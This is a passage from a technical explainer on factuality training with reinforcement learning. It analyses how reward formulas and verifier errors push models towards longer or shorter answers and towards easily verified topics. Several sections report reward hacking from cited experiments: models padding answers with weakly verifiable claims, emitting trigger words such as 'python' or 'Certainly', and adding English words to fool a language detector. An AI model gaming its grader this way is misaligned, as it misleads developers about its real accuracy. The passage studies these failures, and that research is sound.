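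Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "bias". In one sense, an update is unbiased if on average it points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the correct gradient adds up the contributions of all tokens with equal weight. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor preserves this equal weighting, and sign-length coupling is then a property of the correct gradient. In the other sense, an update is unbiased if responses have equal influence whatever their length. If one response has 200 tokens and another has 800, equal token weights give the longer response four times the total weight, so an update can't be unbiased in both senses when lengths differ. Schwab cites a July 2026 paper on this conflict by Ding and colleagues, which examines which kinds of model allow a correct gradient to be neutral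 towards length.

Schwab adds that a biased direction may still improve the model, and works out when it doesn't. In the clearest example, a model has three possible outcomes: a 100-step failure (10% probability), a one-step success (10%), and a 100-step success (80%). Dividing by length gives the short success so much weight that its probability rises, with the increase taken mostly from the long success. The probability of failure also rises slightly, so the expected update makes the model worse even though every reward is correct. With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the short success is more than about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes. It can't happen if all successes share one length and all failures share another, however different the two lengths are.

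Differences of that size are unlikely between ordinary biographies but plausible between a full biography and a one-sentence reply. Even then, the direction of one update doesn't show which rule trains the better model. In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, learning with length division lowered the average reward at first, but the reward then recovered and rose above that of learning without it. A length preference in the reward itself can change a model much more. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), responses became 35% shorter or 34% longer depending on how much of the reward's preference for short answers the training program had removed.

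## How does the scoring formula reward longer or shorter answers?

The formula that turns verdicts into a reward can favour a particular length before the training program calculates any advantage. The table applies five formulas to the same verdicts for the invented group of four responses from the first section.

| Response | Accepted claims | S/T | S/(T + 1) | S/(T + 1) plus detail bonus | F1@20 | All-or-nothing |
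|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.986 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 9 of 12 | 0.750 | 0.692 | 0.923 | 0.563 | 0 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.937 | 0.700 | 0 |
| D | 27 of 40 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.992 | 0.806 | 0 |

Plain precision, S/T, ranks the shortest response first. Adding one to the denominator cuts A's lead over D from 0.200 to 0.119, and a bonus for detail then puts D narrowly ahead. F1@20, which has a target of about 20 accepted claims, completely reverses plain precision's ranking. The all-or-nothing rule gives every response zero because each contains at least one rejected claim, so the model would learn nothing from this group.

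### Plain precision

Suppose the verifier has accepted S of a response's T claims, and the model could add one more claim that has a probability a of passing. The expected score would change by

(S + a)/(T + 1) − S/T = (a − S/T)/(T + 1).

An extra claim raises the expected score only if the chance that the verifier will accept it exceeds the current score. Whether the claim is true affects the expected score only by changing that chance.

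The usual verifier accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If it has accepted 18 of a response's 20 claims, adding a true claim would lower the expected score by about 0.005, because the new claim's 80% chance of acceptance is below the response's current acceptance rate of 90%. Adding a false claim would lower the expected score by 0.038. If the verifier had accepted only 6 of the 20 claims, adding a vague false claim that it accepts half the time would raise the expected score by almost 0.01.

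Over many groups, a model can learn which kinds of claim pass more often than its average. If every claim has the same chance of passing, the expected S/T is the same at any length. In practice, a model may start with well-documented facts and move on to obscure ones. Suppose all the claims are true, the first has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance falls by one percentage point with each further claim. The expected score is then 0.95 for one claim, 0.905 for ten and 0.755 for forty. Perfect verdicts would give all three responses a score of 1, so in this example the incentive to write less comes entirely from verifier errors.

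Scoring by precision can favour short answers even with a perfect verifier, if the model's later claims are more often false. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, though the first is much easier for a model to produce.

### Adding one to the denominator

For a response in the required format, their full reward is

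S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × win.

The second term is the detail bonus. In the third, "win" is 1 if a language model rates the response above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the size of these two terms. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The team tried λ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 for its main model.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also acts like one extra claim that always fails, which lowers a short response's score more than a long one's. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the expected value of S/(T + 1) is 0.64 for 4 claims, 0.76 for 19 and 0.78 for 39. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* makes the same point by rewriting the term as precision × T/(T + 1). If two responses have equal precision, the longer one gets the higher reward even when λ is zero.

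This preference for longer answers is strong only when answers are very short. To match the score of a 39-claim response with an 80% acceptance rate, a 4-claim response would need 97.5% of its claims to pass, but a 19-claim response would need only 82.1%. An extra claim now raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance exceeds S/(T + 1), which is slightly lower than S/T.

The formula's preference for longer answers is proportional to the acceptance rate, so wrong rejections weaken it. An answer with 39 claims scores 0.14 higher than one with 4 when 80% of claims pass, but only 0.035 higher when 20% do. The formula therefore discourages very short answers least on subjects where the verifier rejects most of the true claims.

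### The bonus for detail

The bonus, λ × log(1 + S), grows with the number of accepted claims, but each one adds less than the last. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, going from 10 accepted claims to 20 adds 0.065, while going from 40 to 50 adds 0.022.

An accepted false claim earns the same bonus as an accepted true one, and a rejected true claim earns nothing. Suppose a response has 20 true claims, of which 16 pass, and the model adds ten false ones. If the verifier accepts 10% of the false claims, S/(T + 1) falls from 0.762 to 0.548 while the bonus rises by less than 0.01 at λ = 0.1, so the total reward falls. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of them, perhaps because the search returns pages about the right subject that don't show whether the claims are true, S/(T + 1) falls only to 0.742 and the bonus rises by about 0.034. The total reward then rises, although the response's true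 precision has dropped from 100% to 67%. With λ = 0.01, the same ten claims would lower the total reward.

The effect of the added 1 fades as a response gets longer, but the effect of the bonus doesn't fade relative to precision. In a long response with acceptance rate q, one more claim changes precision by about (a − q)/T and the bonus by about a × λ/(q × T). The claim therefore raises the total if

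a > q²/(q + λ).

At λ = 0.1, this threshold is about 71% when 80% of the existing claims pass, and 32% when 40% pass. So the bonus makes weak claims more worthwhile at any length, and it lowers the threshold proportionally more when the acceptance rate is low.

The bonus can also outweigh the "win" term, which is the only part of the reward that depends on relevance. A win is worth 0.1. With λ = 0.1, a response can make up for losing by increasing its accepted claims from 9 to about 26. With λ = 0.01, 1 + S would have to grow about 22,000-fold.

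### F1@K

F1@K combines precision with a target number of accepted claims, K. Song and colleagues took it from SAFE and made it VeriScore's final score. They define recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and F1@K as the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Below the target, this simplifies to 2 × S/(T + K). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the previous formula's smoothed precision with K in place of 1, as if the response contained K extra claims that always fail, so the incentive to write more is stronger. If exactly 80% of claims pass and K is 20, a response with ten claims scores 0.53 and one with 25 scores 0.89. Recall reaches 1 at 25 claims, so adding more at the same acceptance rate leaves the score at 0.89.

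Weak claims are much more likely to raise the score of a short answer than a long one. While a response has fewer accepted claims than the target K, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance exceeds S/(T + K), where S is the number of accepted claims and T is the total number of claims. With a target of 20, this threshold is only 27% for a response with 8 of 10 claims accepted, so adding even a false claim with a 30% chance of passing raises the expected score. Once 20 claims have been accepted, only precision matters, and at the same 80% precision an extra claim needs about an 80% chance of acceptance to raise the expected score.

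When the verifier wrongly rejects true claims, a response needs more claims before its score stops rising. It needs K/q claims to reach the target of K accepted claims, where q is the acceptance rate. For K = 20, that is 25 claims at an acceptance rate of 80% and 40 at 50%. If the verifier rejects half the true claims about a little-known person, the formula rewards a longer answer about that person than about a famous one, provided the model has enough true claims to add. False claims that the verifier accepts also count towards the target, so they reduce the number of claims needed to reach it.

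The choice of K can also matter more than differences between models. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response across all models in a domain, so K changes when someone adds or removes a model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that such a change could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. A response with 8 of 10 claims accepted scores 0.80 if K is 10, 0.53 if K is 20 and 0.32 if K is 40.

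Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject this recall measure as semi-arbitrary and add that it can exceed 1. Song and colleagues limit recall to 1, so the latter objection doesn't apply to their definition. The objection that the measure is semi-arbitrary is stronger, since a median for a whole domain is a poor guide to how many relevant facts exist for one prompt.

When K is very high, the formula steadily rewards longer answers. The training method FactAlign, which *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also tested, labels a response as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's own average. At an 80% acceptance rate, F1@100 would keep rising until the response had 125 claims, far more than an ordinary biography contains.

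### Rewards for coverage

Some rewards measure only how much a response covers of a prepared list, such as a rubric of what a good answer should contain. A claim outside the list does not lower the score, and may raise it if the grader mistakes the claim for a listed point. These grading errors therefore favour longer answers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Eat Your Precision* that training on such rewards made responses more verbose and added unnecessary or false content. Their remedy adds a precision term that requires each part of a response to be both necessary and correct.

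*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response for the share of a checklist it covers. The checklist contains facts that the untrained model stated in sampled answers and that a verifier then confirmed. The reward also includes the precision of the statements about checklist items, an average truthfulness score for the response's claims and a penalty for excessive length.

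One version of the truthfulness score covers only claims outside the checklist and equals 1 if there are none. Adding one outside claim with a truthfulness score of 0.9 lowers this term from 1 to 0.9, but adding more claims with the same score does not lower it further. The term therefore penalizes the first outside claim most, even if that claim is true and the truthfulness model scores it only slightly below 1.

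### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A response gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They argue that withholding partial credit makes the reward harder to exploit by changing style.

Binary RAR checks the whole response in one pass. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that works claim by claim. Its factuality term is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, and 0 otherwise.

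If a response passes only when the verifier accepts every claim, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of passing is the product of the claims' chances of acceptance. Adding a claim therefore lowers the expected reward unless that claim is certain to be accepted. Suppose every claim is true and the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. A response with T claims passes with probability 0.98^T, which is 82% for ten claims and 45% for forty. Under S/T, the fraction of claims accepted, the expected score would be 0.98 at both lengths.

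The model's real mistakes add to this pressure. If 5% of its claims are false and the verifier catches them all, a forty-claim answer would pass 13% of the time without wrong rejections and 6% of the time with them. At the 6% rate, all four answers in a group would fail about 79% of the time, leaving no difference in score to learn from.

Correlation between wrong rejections reduces the pressure towards brevity. The next table keeps their average rate at 2% but changes how they cluster. In the third column, the error rate varies between responses and follows a beta distribution with a rho of 0.1, a standard model for varying probabilities. In the last column, one response in twenty has a bad search that causes the verifier to reject 40% of its true claims, and the other responses have no wrong rejections.

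| True claims in the response | Passes, independent errors | Passes, rho = 0.1 | Passes, errors only after a bad search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 40 | 45% | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 63% | 95% |

Once a response has failed, a second wrong rejection has no further effect. More responses therefore pass when the errors are concentrated in fewer of them, and long responses benefit most. An averaged score, by contrast, becomes less reliable when errors are correlated. The bad searches still cause undeserved failures, but they affect ten-claim and hundred-claim responses almost equally.

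Correlation also causes problems when the verifier wrongly accepts false claims. Suppose it misses 30% of them. A response with three false claims would pass about 3% of the time if the misses were independent, but 30% of the time if the verifier always missed all three or none. The second and third false claims would then add no penalty.

Binary RAR may not follow these calculations closely, because its verifier doesn't judge claims separately. It reads up to eight passages of 512 tokens for the whole response, or about 4,100 tokens of evidence. In the same study, the VeriScore reward allowed up to four passages of 256 tokens per claim, or about 41,000 tokens for a forty-claim response. Because Binary RAR's evidence is capped, a longer response probably has more claims that no passage covers, and the verifier can't detect an error unless a passage contradicts it. Missed errors could offset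 some of the pressure to be brief.

An answer with no claims is the safest choice under both rules. Binary RAR gives full reward for "I don't know", and Wang, Yang and colleagues count a refusal without claims as correct in their evaluation. To keep answers informative, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a penalty for moving away from the original model, since the reward itself doesn't require information.

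Wang, Yang and colleagues instead penalise low information density, subtracting 0.2 from the reward if a response answers the question without extra detail, 0.1 if it adds some information, and nothing if it is rich in detail. Suppose an answer without extra detail has ten true claims and a rich one has forty. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims independently, the longer answer's chance of passing is 0.37 lower, so the shorter answer has the higher expected reward. With a rho of 0.1, the difference is only 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 penalty, so the longer answer has the higher expected reward. The formula can therefore favour either length at the same average error rate, depending on how correlated the errors are.

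The team also tried a reward based on the number of claims relative to the original model's response. Unlike the detail bonus of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, it credits every claim, including false claims that the verifier correctly rejects.

### Claims without evidence

The formulas so far require a yes-or-no verdict on each claim, but many searches find no evidence for or against a claim. A training program can count such a claim as false, leave it out of both S and T, give it partial credit, or count it as acceptable.

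Suppose a response has ten claims, nine supported and one contradicted. The model could add ten true claims about an obscure part of the subject. The search finds support for four of these and nothing on the other six. Or the model could add ten invented claims, and the search finds nothing on any of them.

| Treatment of claims without evidence | Original ten claims | With ten true claims added | With ten invented claims added |
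|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Give a credit of 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Leave out | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Count as acceptable | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first treatment, which VeriScore uses, penalizes the obscure true claims, so it favours the short response. Leaving out claims without evidence makes it worthwhile to add the true claims but also removes the penalty for adding invented ones. Counting claims without evidence as acceptable rewards both additions equally. In these figures, no treatment both rewards the true claims and penalizes the invented ones, because the verifier finds no evidence for most claims of either kind.

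To reduce noise from failed searches, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a "conflict-only" version of VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. If all the documents retrieved for a prompt are irrelevant, every response gets the same score, and the error cancels in the group comparison.

Partial credit follows the rule for an extra claim under S/T. A claim worth 0.25 raises the average only if the current score is below 0.25, so it discourages detail in most responses but encourages padding in very weak ones. *Nomad* (2026), which grades reports against their cited sources, gives 0.25 when it can't retrieve the cited content, on the grounds that unavailable content is not a direct contradiction. It gives 0.5 for partial support.

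The treatment of inconclusive claims matters a great deal in Song and colleagues' sample, where 42% of claims were inconclusive and only 3% were contradicted. If inconclusive claims count as false, adding a random claim from the sample would raise the expected score of a response that currently scores below 0.55. That threshold rises to 0.66 if each inconclusive claim gets a credit of 0.25, to 0.95 if the program leaves these claims out, and to 0.97 if it counts them as acceptable.

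All-or-nothing rewards are even more sensitive to length. If verdicts were independent and every claim resembled that sample, a ten-claim response would pass only 0.3% of the time when each claim needs support, but 75% of the time when the verifier looks only for contradictions. A forty-claim response would pass the contradiction check 32% of the time.

These alternatives work only if the verifier can tell a contradiction from a lack of evidence. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow a verdict of "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without that rule, a simple judge counts missing evidence as refutation and overcounts false claims. If a verifier mislabeled even 5% of the inconclusive claims in Song and colleagues' sample as contradicted, the number of contradictions would rise from 9 to about 16. The added false alarms would affect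 about 2% of all claims, similar to the error rate in the all-or-nothing example.

A response with no claims also needs a scoring rule, because S/T is undefined for it. The model trained with the FAITH method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* averaged only 0.1 claims per response on one set of prompts. Its precision was 0.101 when responses without claims scored zero and 0.781 when they were left out. In a training reward, scoring these responses zero discourages the model from giving empty answers, and leaving them out removes that penalty.

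### Length pressure by formula and error

The directions below come from the formulas, with other properties of the responses held equal.

| Formula | Verifier error | Length pressure |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | Wrong rejections, equally common for all true claims | None |
| S/T | Wrong rejections, more common for later claims | Shorter |
| S/T | Wrong acceptances, at a rate above the current score | Longer |
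| S/(T + 1) | Wrong rejections, equally common for all true claims | Longer, but less than with perfect verdicts |
| Detail bonus | Wrong acceptances | Longer |
| F1@K | Wrong rejections | Longer, because reaching K takes more claims |
| Coverage of a list | Wrong acceptances | Longer |
| All-or-nothing | Independent wrong rejections | Shorter |
| All-or-nothing | Correlated wrong rejections | Shorter, but less than with independent errors |
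| S/T, no evidence counts as false | Missing evidence for true claims | Shorter |
| S/T, no evidence left out | Missing evidence for false claims | None |
| S/T, no evidence counts as acceptable | Missing evidence for false claims | Longer |

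## How can verifier errors change what a model chooses to write about?

Most prompts leave the model a choice of content as well as length. When asked about a company, it can describe the best-known product or the early years. When asked for important women in chemistry, it can name Marie Curie or someone mentioned only in a university archive. It can also write that a factory opened in March 1962 or just in the 1960s. If the verifier accepts one kind of true claim more readily than another, responses with more claims of that kind tend to get higher advantages, and training makes those responses more likely.

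### How small pushes add up

In the earlier company example, a response about the product had an expected score of 0.680, while a more accurate response about the early years had 0.6025. The early-years score minus the product score, d, is −0.0775. With forty claims per response and independent errors, random verifier noise typically changes this difference by about 0.076, so it can easily hide the bias in any one group.

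Over many groups, the bias outweighs the random errors. The gap adds up in proportion to the number of comparisons, but random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 comparisons, the gaps sum to −7.75 and the random errors to about 0.76 in either direction. After 10,000, the gaps sum to −775 and the random errors to about 7.6.

The same happens when the model mixes topics. Suppose two forty-claim responses devote 40% and 60% of their claims to the early years. Their expected scores differ by only 0.0155, about a fifth of the noise. When the differences are summed over many such comparisons, the expected gap equals the typical noise after about 24 comparisons and is ten times the noise after 2,400.

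### A small model of topic choice

Let x be the share of responses to one prompt that cover the early years, while all the others cover the product. In a large group, the expected Dr. GRPO advantage is (1 − x) × d for an early-years response and −x × d for a product response. If each type becomes more or less common in proportion to its advantage, then

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × d.

Rad and colleagues describe GRPO with equations of this kind, known as replicator dynamics. They compare the process to natural selection, in which types that do better than average become more common.

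Under this equation, the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x) falls by 0.0775 per unit of time. The logarithm is 0 when x is 50% and −2.20 when x is 10%, so x takes 2.20 ÷ 0.0775, or about 28, time units to fall from 50% to 10%. The number of updates per time unit depends on the learning rate. The table extends this calculation.

| Time | Share covering the early years | Average score | Average true precision | True claims wrongly rejected |
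|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.641 | 0.775 | 18.7% |
| 28 | 10% | 0.672 | 0.715 | 8.0% |
| 59 | 1% | 0.679 | 0.702 | 5.3% |

A developer would see the reward rise steadily while the answers became less accurate. The verifier would also seem to improve, because the model would write fewer of the claims that the verifier wrongly rejects. With perfect verdicts, d would be +0.15, and the early-years share would instead rise from 50% to 90% in about 15 time units.

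The calculation assumes that there are only two types of response, that precision and error rates on each topic stay constant, and that groups are large. It also assumes that updates for other prompts don't affect this one. That last assumption could make the estimate too low if a habit of skipping early years carries over from one company to the next, or too high if training on prompts about history counteracts that habit.

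The type of update affects the speed of this change. Rad and colleagues derive this equation for updates that limit how far the model's probabilities move at each step. For a plain gradient step, they replace x × (1 − x) with its square, which keeps the direction of change the same but slows it when either topic is rare. The fall from 10% to 1% then takes about seven times as long as the fall from 50% to 10%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can speed up the change, because it gives a small d as much influence as a large one if topic is the only source of differences in score.

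Many training programs penalize a model for moving away from the original model, and this penalty would stop the drift partway. If the penalty has weight β and x starts at 50%, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is where ln(x/(1 − x)) = d/β. The early-years share would settle at about 32% with β = 0.1, but below 0.1% with β = 0.01.

Topics can also narrow without any verifier error, so a narrower range of topics after training doesn't prove that the verifier is biased. Rad and colleagues find that in the plain-gradient version, the most common of several equally correct types of answer eventually replaces the others, even when every verdict is correct.

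### Topics that never appear in the samples

When x is exactly zero, its rate of change is also zero, whatever the value of d. Training rewards only responses the model has written, so if none of them mentions the company's charity work, none can be rewarded for mentioning it, even if the verifier would accept every claim about it. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. In a real model, a missing topic might still become more likely as a side effect of other updates, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

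A similar problem arises with rare topics. If each response has a 50% chance of covering the early years, a group of four has a 94% chance of including at least one that does. The group's chance falls to 34% if each response has a 10% chance, and to 4% if each has a 1% chance. A group without such a response gives the training program no direct information about the topic.

Repairing the verifier late in training may therefore not bring a topic back. If every verdict were correct from then on, the equation predicts that the early-years share would return to 50% in about 15 time units from 10%, 31 from 1% and 61 from 0.01%. At 0.01%, however, only about one in 2,500 groups of four samples would contain the topic, so recovery would depend on those rare samples.

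### Random and systematic errors in a controlled experiment

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from systematic verifier errors, using problems whose answers a program can always determine. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps with four answers per problem. In each run, they added one kind of error to a correct checker and tracked both true accuracy and the faulty reward.

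The random errors reversed the reward for 20% or 50% of either the correct answers or the wrong ones. The systematic errors depended on the answer itself. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, while others accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, or any answer that contained a chosen word.

With random errors, Qwen learned more slowly but finished within four percentage points of the accuracy it reached with a correct checker. Rejecting correct answers that contained the formatting mark also mainly delayed learning, because the models learned to leave the mark out. Accepting wrong answers did far more harm. When the checker accepted near misses or any answer containing "Certainly", Qwen finished roughly 15 to 20 points lower and OLMo about 40 points lower. When it accepted any answer containing "python", both models' accuracy ended close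 to zero.

The two words had different effects because models wrote different kinds of responses with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number that they presented as the program's output.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. In one test, the team halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the original, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. This may be because it steadily pushed the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

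### Which systematic errors models learn

To find out what determines the harm, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training. They also measured its conditional advantage, the average advantage of answers containing the phrase when a correct checker assigns the rewards. A positive value means these answers are better than average. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes.

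| Phrase that the checker accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the instructions instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear, so they did little harm. Phrases with a positive advantage spread along with correct answers, even when they were rare at first, and accuracy then stopped rising because nearly every answer earned the full reward.

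Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. That product is a rough guide at best. Its magnitude is similar for "let me verify" (−0.008) and "add the first" (+0.011), but accuracy was 17 points lower with the second phrase. Egashira and colleagues discuss the two factors separately and don't multiply them.

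In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a different product for mathematics problems, multiplying a faulty answer pattern's starting frequency by the judge's false-positive rate. This product correctly predicted which pattern a model would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred.

A model may not learn to exploit a systematic verifier error that occurs only some of the time. When the checker rewarded "python" in only half of the wrong answers that contained it, Egashira and colleagues found that the model no longer exploited the word and training was only slightly slower. This is probably because correct arithmetic, once the model had learned it, was rewarded almost every time. The topic bias in the company example is also partial, since the verifier still accepts 70% of true claims about the early years. But in that case writing about other topics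 earns a higher average reward, so the partial bias is enough to change what the model writes about.

Models can also learn a judge's preferences in tasks other than arithmetic. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions with a language model as judge. They added a bonus for one property at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It generally did so sooner when the property tended to accompany good answers early in training. The team suggests that the properties in the other two settings were too rare for the model to discover.

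Some natural errors don't produce this kind of learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests sometimes accepted wrong programs. These made up 8.8% of the rewarded programs, and close to half of a large audited set were in fact wrong. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points compared with stricter tests. The study attributes the increase to "selection rather than learning". Gupta and Joshi report that the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps and that accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

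If an evidence gap in claim checking affects only one aspect of the subject, the model can avoid it by writing about another aspect. It can't avoid a gap that affects the whole prompt, because it doesn't choose its prompts. Similarly, it can't seek out programming tasks with leaky tests.

### When random errors also lower final accuracy

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning. Rad and colleagues predict the same from a theoretical analysis. With a Youden index of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps but should eventually reach the same accuracy as with perfect verdicts, provided the model sometimes produces correct answers.

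In practice, training with verifier errors often ends at lower accuracy. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, OLMo reached 93.5% with a correct checker but only 80.0% when the checker randomly rejected half of the correct answers. In Rad and colleagues' programming test, the two verifiers with an index of 0.3 left accuracy about five and six points below the 20.8% reached without errors. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors in El Mansouri and colleagues' work, depending on the model.

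These results don't necessarily contradict the theory, which describes what happens if training continues long enough with no penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training, with such a penalty and no limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about six points. With the penalty, the theory predicts that training can settle at a lower accuracy when the verifier is noisy, so more steps alone may not help.

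Lower accuracy is a separate problem from a change of topic. Errors unrelated to the topic don't consistently push the model toward one subject over another, although chance can still shift its choices in a single run. Rad and colleagues compare this random shift to genetic drift. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses per group.

### From arithmetic to topics

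Egashira, Lyu and Rad and their colleagues used reasoning tasks with a definite right answer. Wang and colleagues used open-ended tasks, which are closer to factuality training, but their bonuses rewarded wording, format and tone rather than subject matter. None of these studies trained a model on verdicts about separate claims and compared the topics it covered before and after training. Drift towards easily verified topics is therefore still a prediction from the mechanism.

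Chen and colleagues found that training without a relevance reward raised precision and detail, partly because the model wrote more general statements that were less relevant to the question. This is the closest sign that verifier errors can change what a model writes about, but a perfect verifier could have led to the same change because general statements are more likely to be true.

Topic bias comes mainly from wrong rejections. In the arithmetic experiments, systematic wrong rejections usually only delayed gains in accuracy, but they could also change how a model wrote its answers. In one extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the program detecting the language. Accuracy results alone don't show that topic bias is mild,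 because Qwen's switch to Chinese did not make its arithmetic worse, yet an English-speaking user would have noticed it at once.

A model can also avoid wrong rejections by dropping a topic, but this removes information from the answer. Dropping a topic may be easier to learn than a new language, because many responses already concentrate on well-documented facts. If the model also knows those facts best, precision may rise as coverage narrows, and anyone tracking only accuracy would miss the lost coverage.

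### Is avoiding unverifiable claims a fault?

A developer may want a model to leave out details that nobody can confirm, because a biography without them is safer than one that includes them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes vague answers as "not necessarily bad" and as one way to improve factuality without refusing to answer.

Other methods encourage such caution deliberately. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a requested level of accuracy by dropping the details it is least certain about. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its responses contained only verified facts, compared with none from the baseline methods. Li and colleagues reward claims that are likely to lie within the original model's reliable knowledge, without using a search engine during training.

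Both methods remove a claim because the model is unlikely to have learned whether it is true. A verifier with gaps in its evidence removes a claim because the search found no support for it, which is a good reason only if such claims are usually false. In the company example, avoiding the early years would improve accuracy if fewer than 70% of the claims about them were true. But the verifier scores the product response higher until that figure passes 97%, so between 70% and 97%, training steers the model away from the more accurate answer.

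A claim that one automatic search can't support may be easy to confirm in another way. In Factcheck-Bench, more than half of the claims that the first search left undecided turned out to be true, and these concerned specialist or little-known matters. A model that learns to avoid such claims becomes less useful to people who need that information, since they can find well-known facts almost anywhere.

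Readers also can't tell that something is missing. *Factuality on Demand* lets users choose how cautious an answer should be, but someone reading a biography that omits its subject's early years has no such sign that the model left them out. The model could write that it couldn't confirm details of that period, but S/T wouldn't reward this sentence because it contains no claim about the subject for the verifier to check.

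The case for caution doesn't apply to wrong acceptances. If a verifier accepts unsupported claims about famous subjects because there is plenty of related text, a model can raise its score by switching to those subjects and inventing plausible details.

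## What have factuality training experiments shown about length and topic?

Changing the reward in factuality training clearly changes the length and relevance of a model's answers. It is much harder to tell whether verifier errors contribute to these changes, because a perfect verifier would create many of the same incentives.

Chen and colleagues, who provide the most detailed evidence, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected responses, and then reinforcement learning with four responses per prompt and Dr. GRPO's advantages. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and checked the claims during training. For the final test on six collections of prompts, the team used the original VeriScore with different models. GPT-4o also compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, and the win rate is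 the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

### Choosing the most precise of ten answers

The untrained model wrote ten responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, and the team kept the response with the highest precision for each prompt as a fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning, the model's precision on the test prompts rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

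Chen and colleagues note that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. But noise in the scores of short responses could also have contributed. In an invented example, five of ten responses have ten claims each and the other five have forty. All the claims are true, and the verifier accepts each with 80% probability, independently of the others. A short response then gets the highest score about 80% of the time, if ties are split evenly. The top-scoring responses would average 16 claims, compared with 25 for all ten.

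The same noise would not favour short responses under Dr. GRPO, because unlucky short responses lose as much on average as lucky ones gain. Keeping only the top response favours short ones because the low scores of unlucky responses have no effect on training. Correlated errors would weaken this preference by making long responses noisy too. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier and beta-distributed error rates, a short response would rank first about 70% of the time.

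A perfect verifier could produce the same preference. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, a short response would again come first 80% of the time, because a model is more likely to get ten claims right by luck than forty. The fall in supported claims therefore can't show how much of the selection came from verifier noise, from luck in what the model wrote, or from real differences between cautious and detailed responses.

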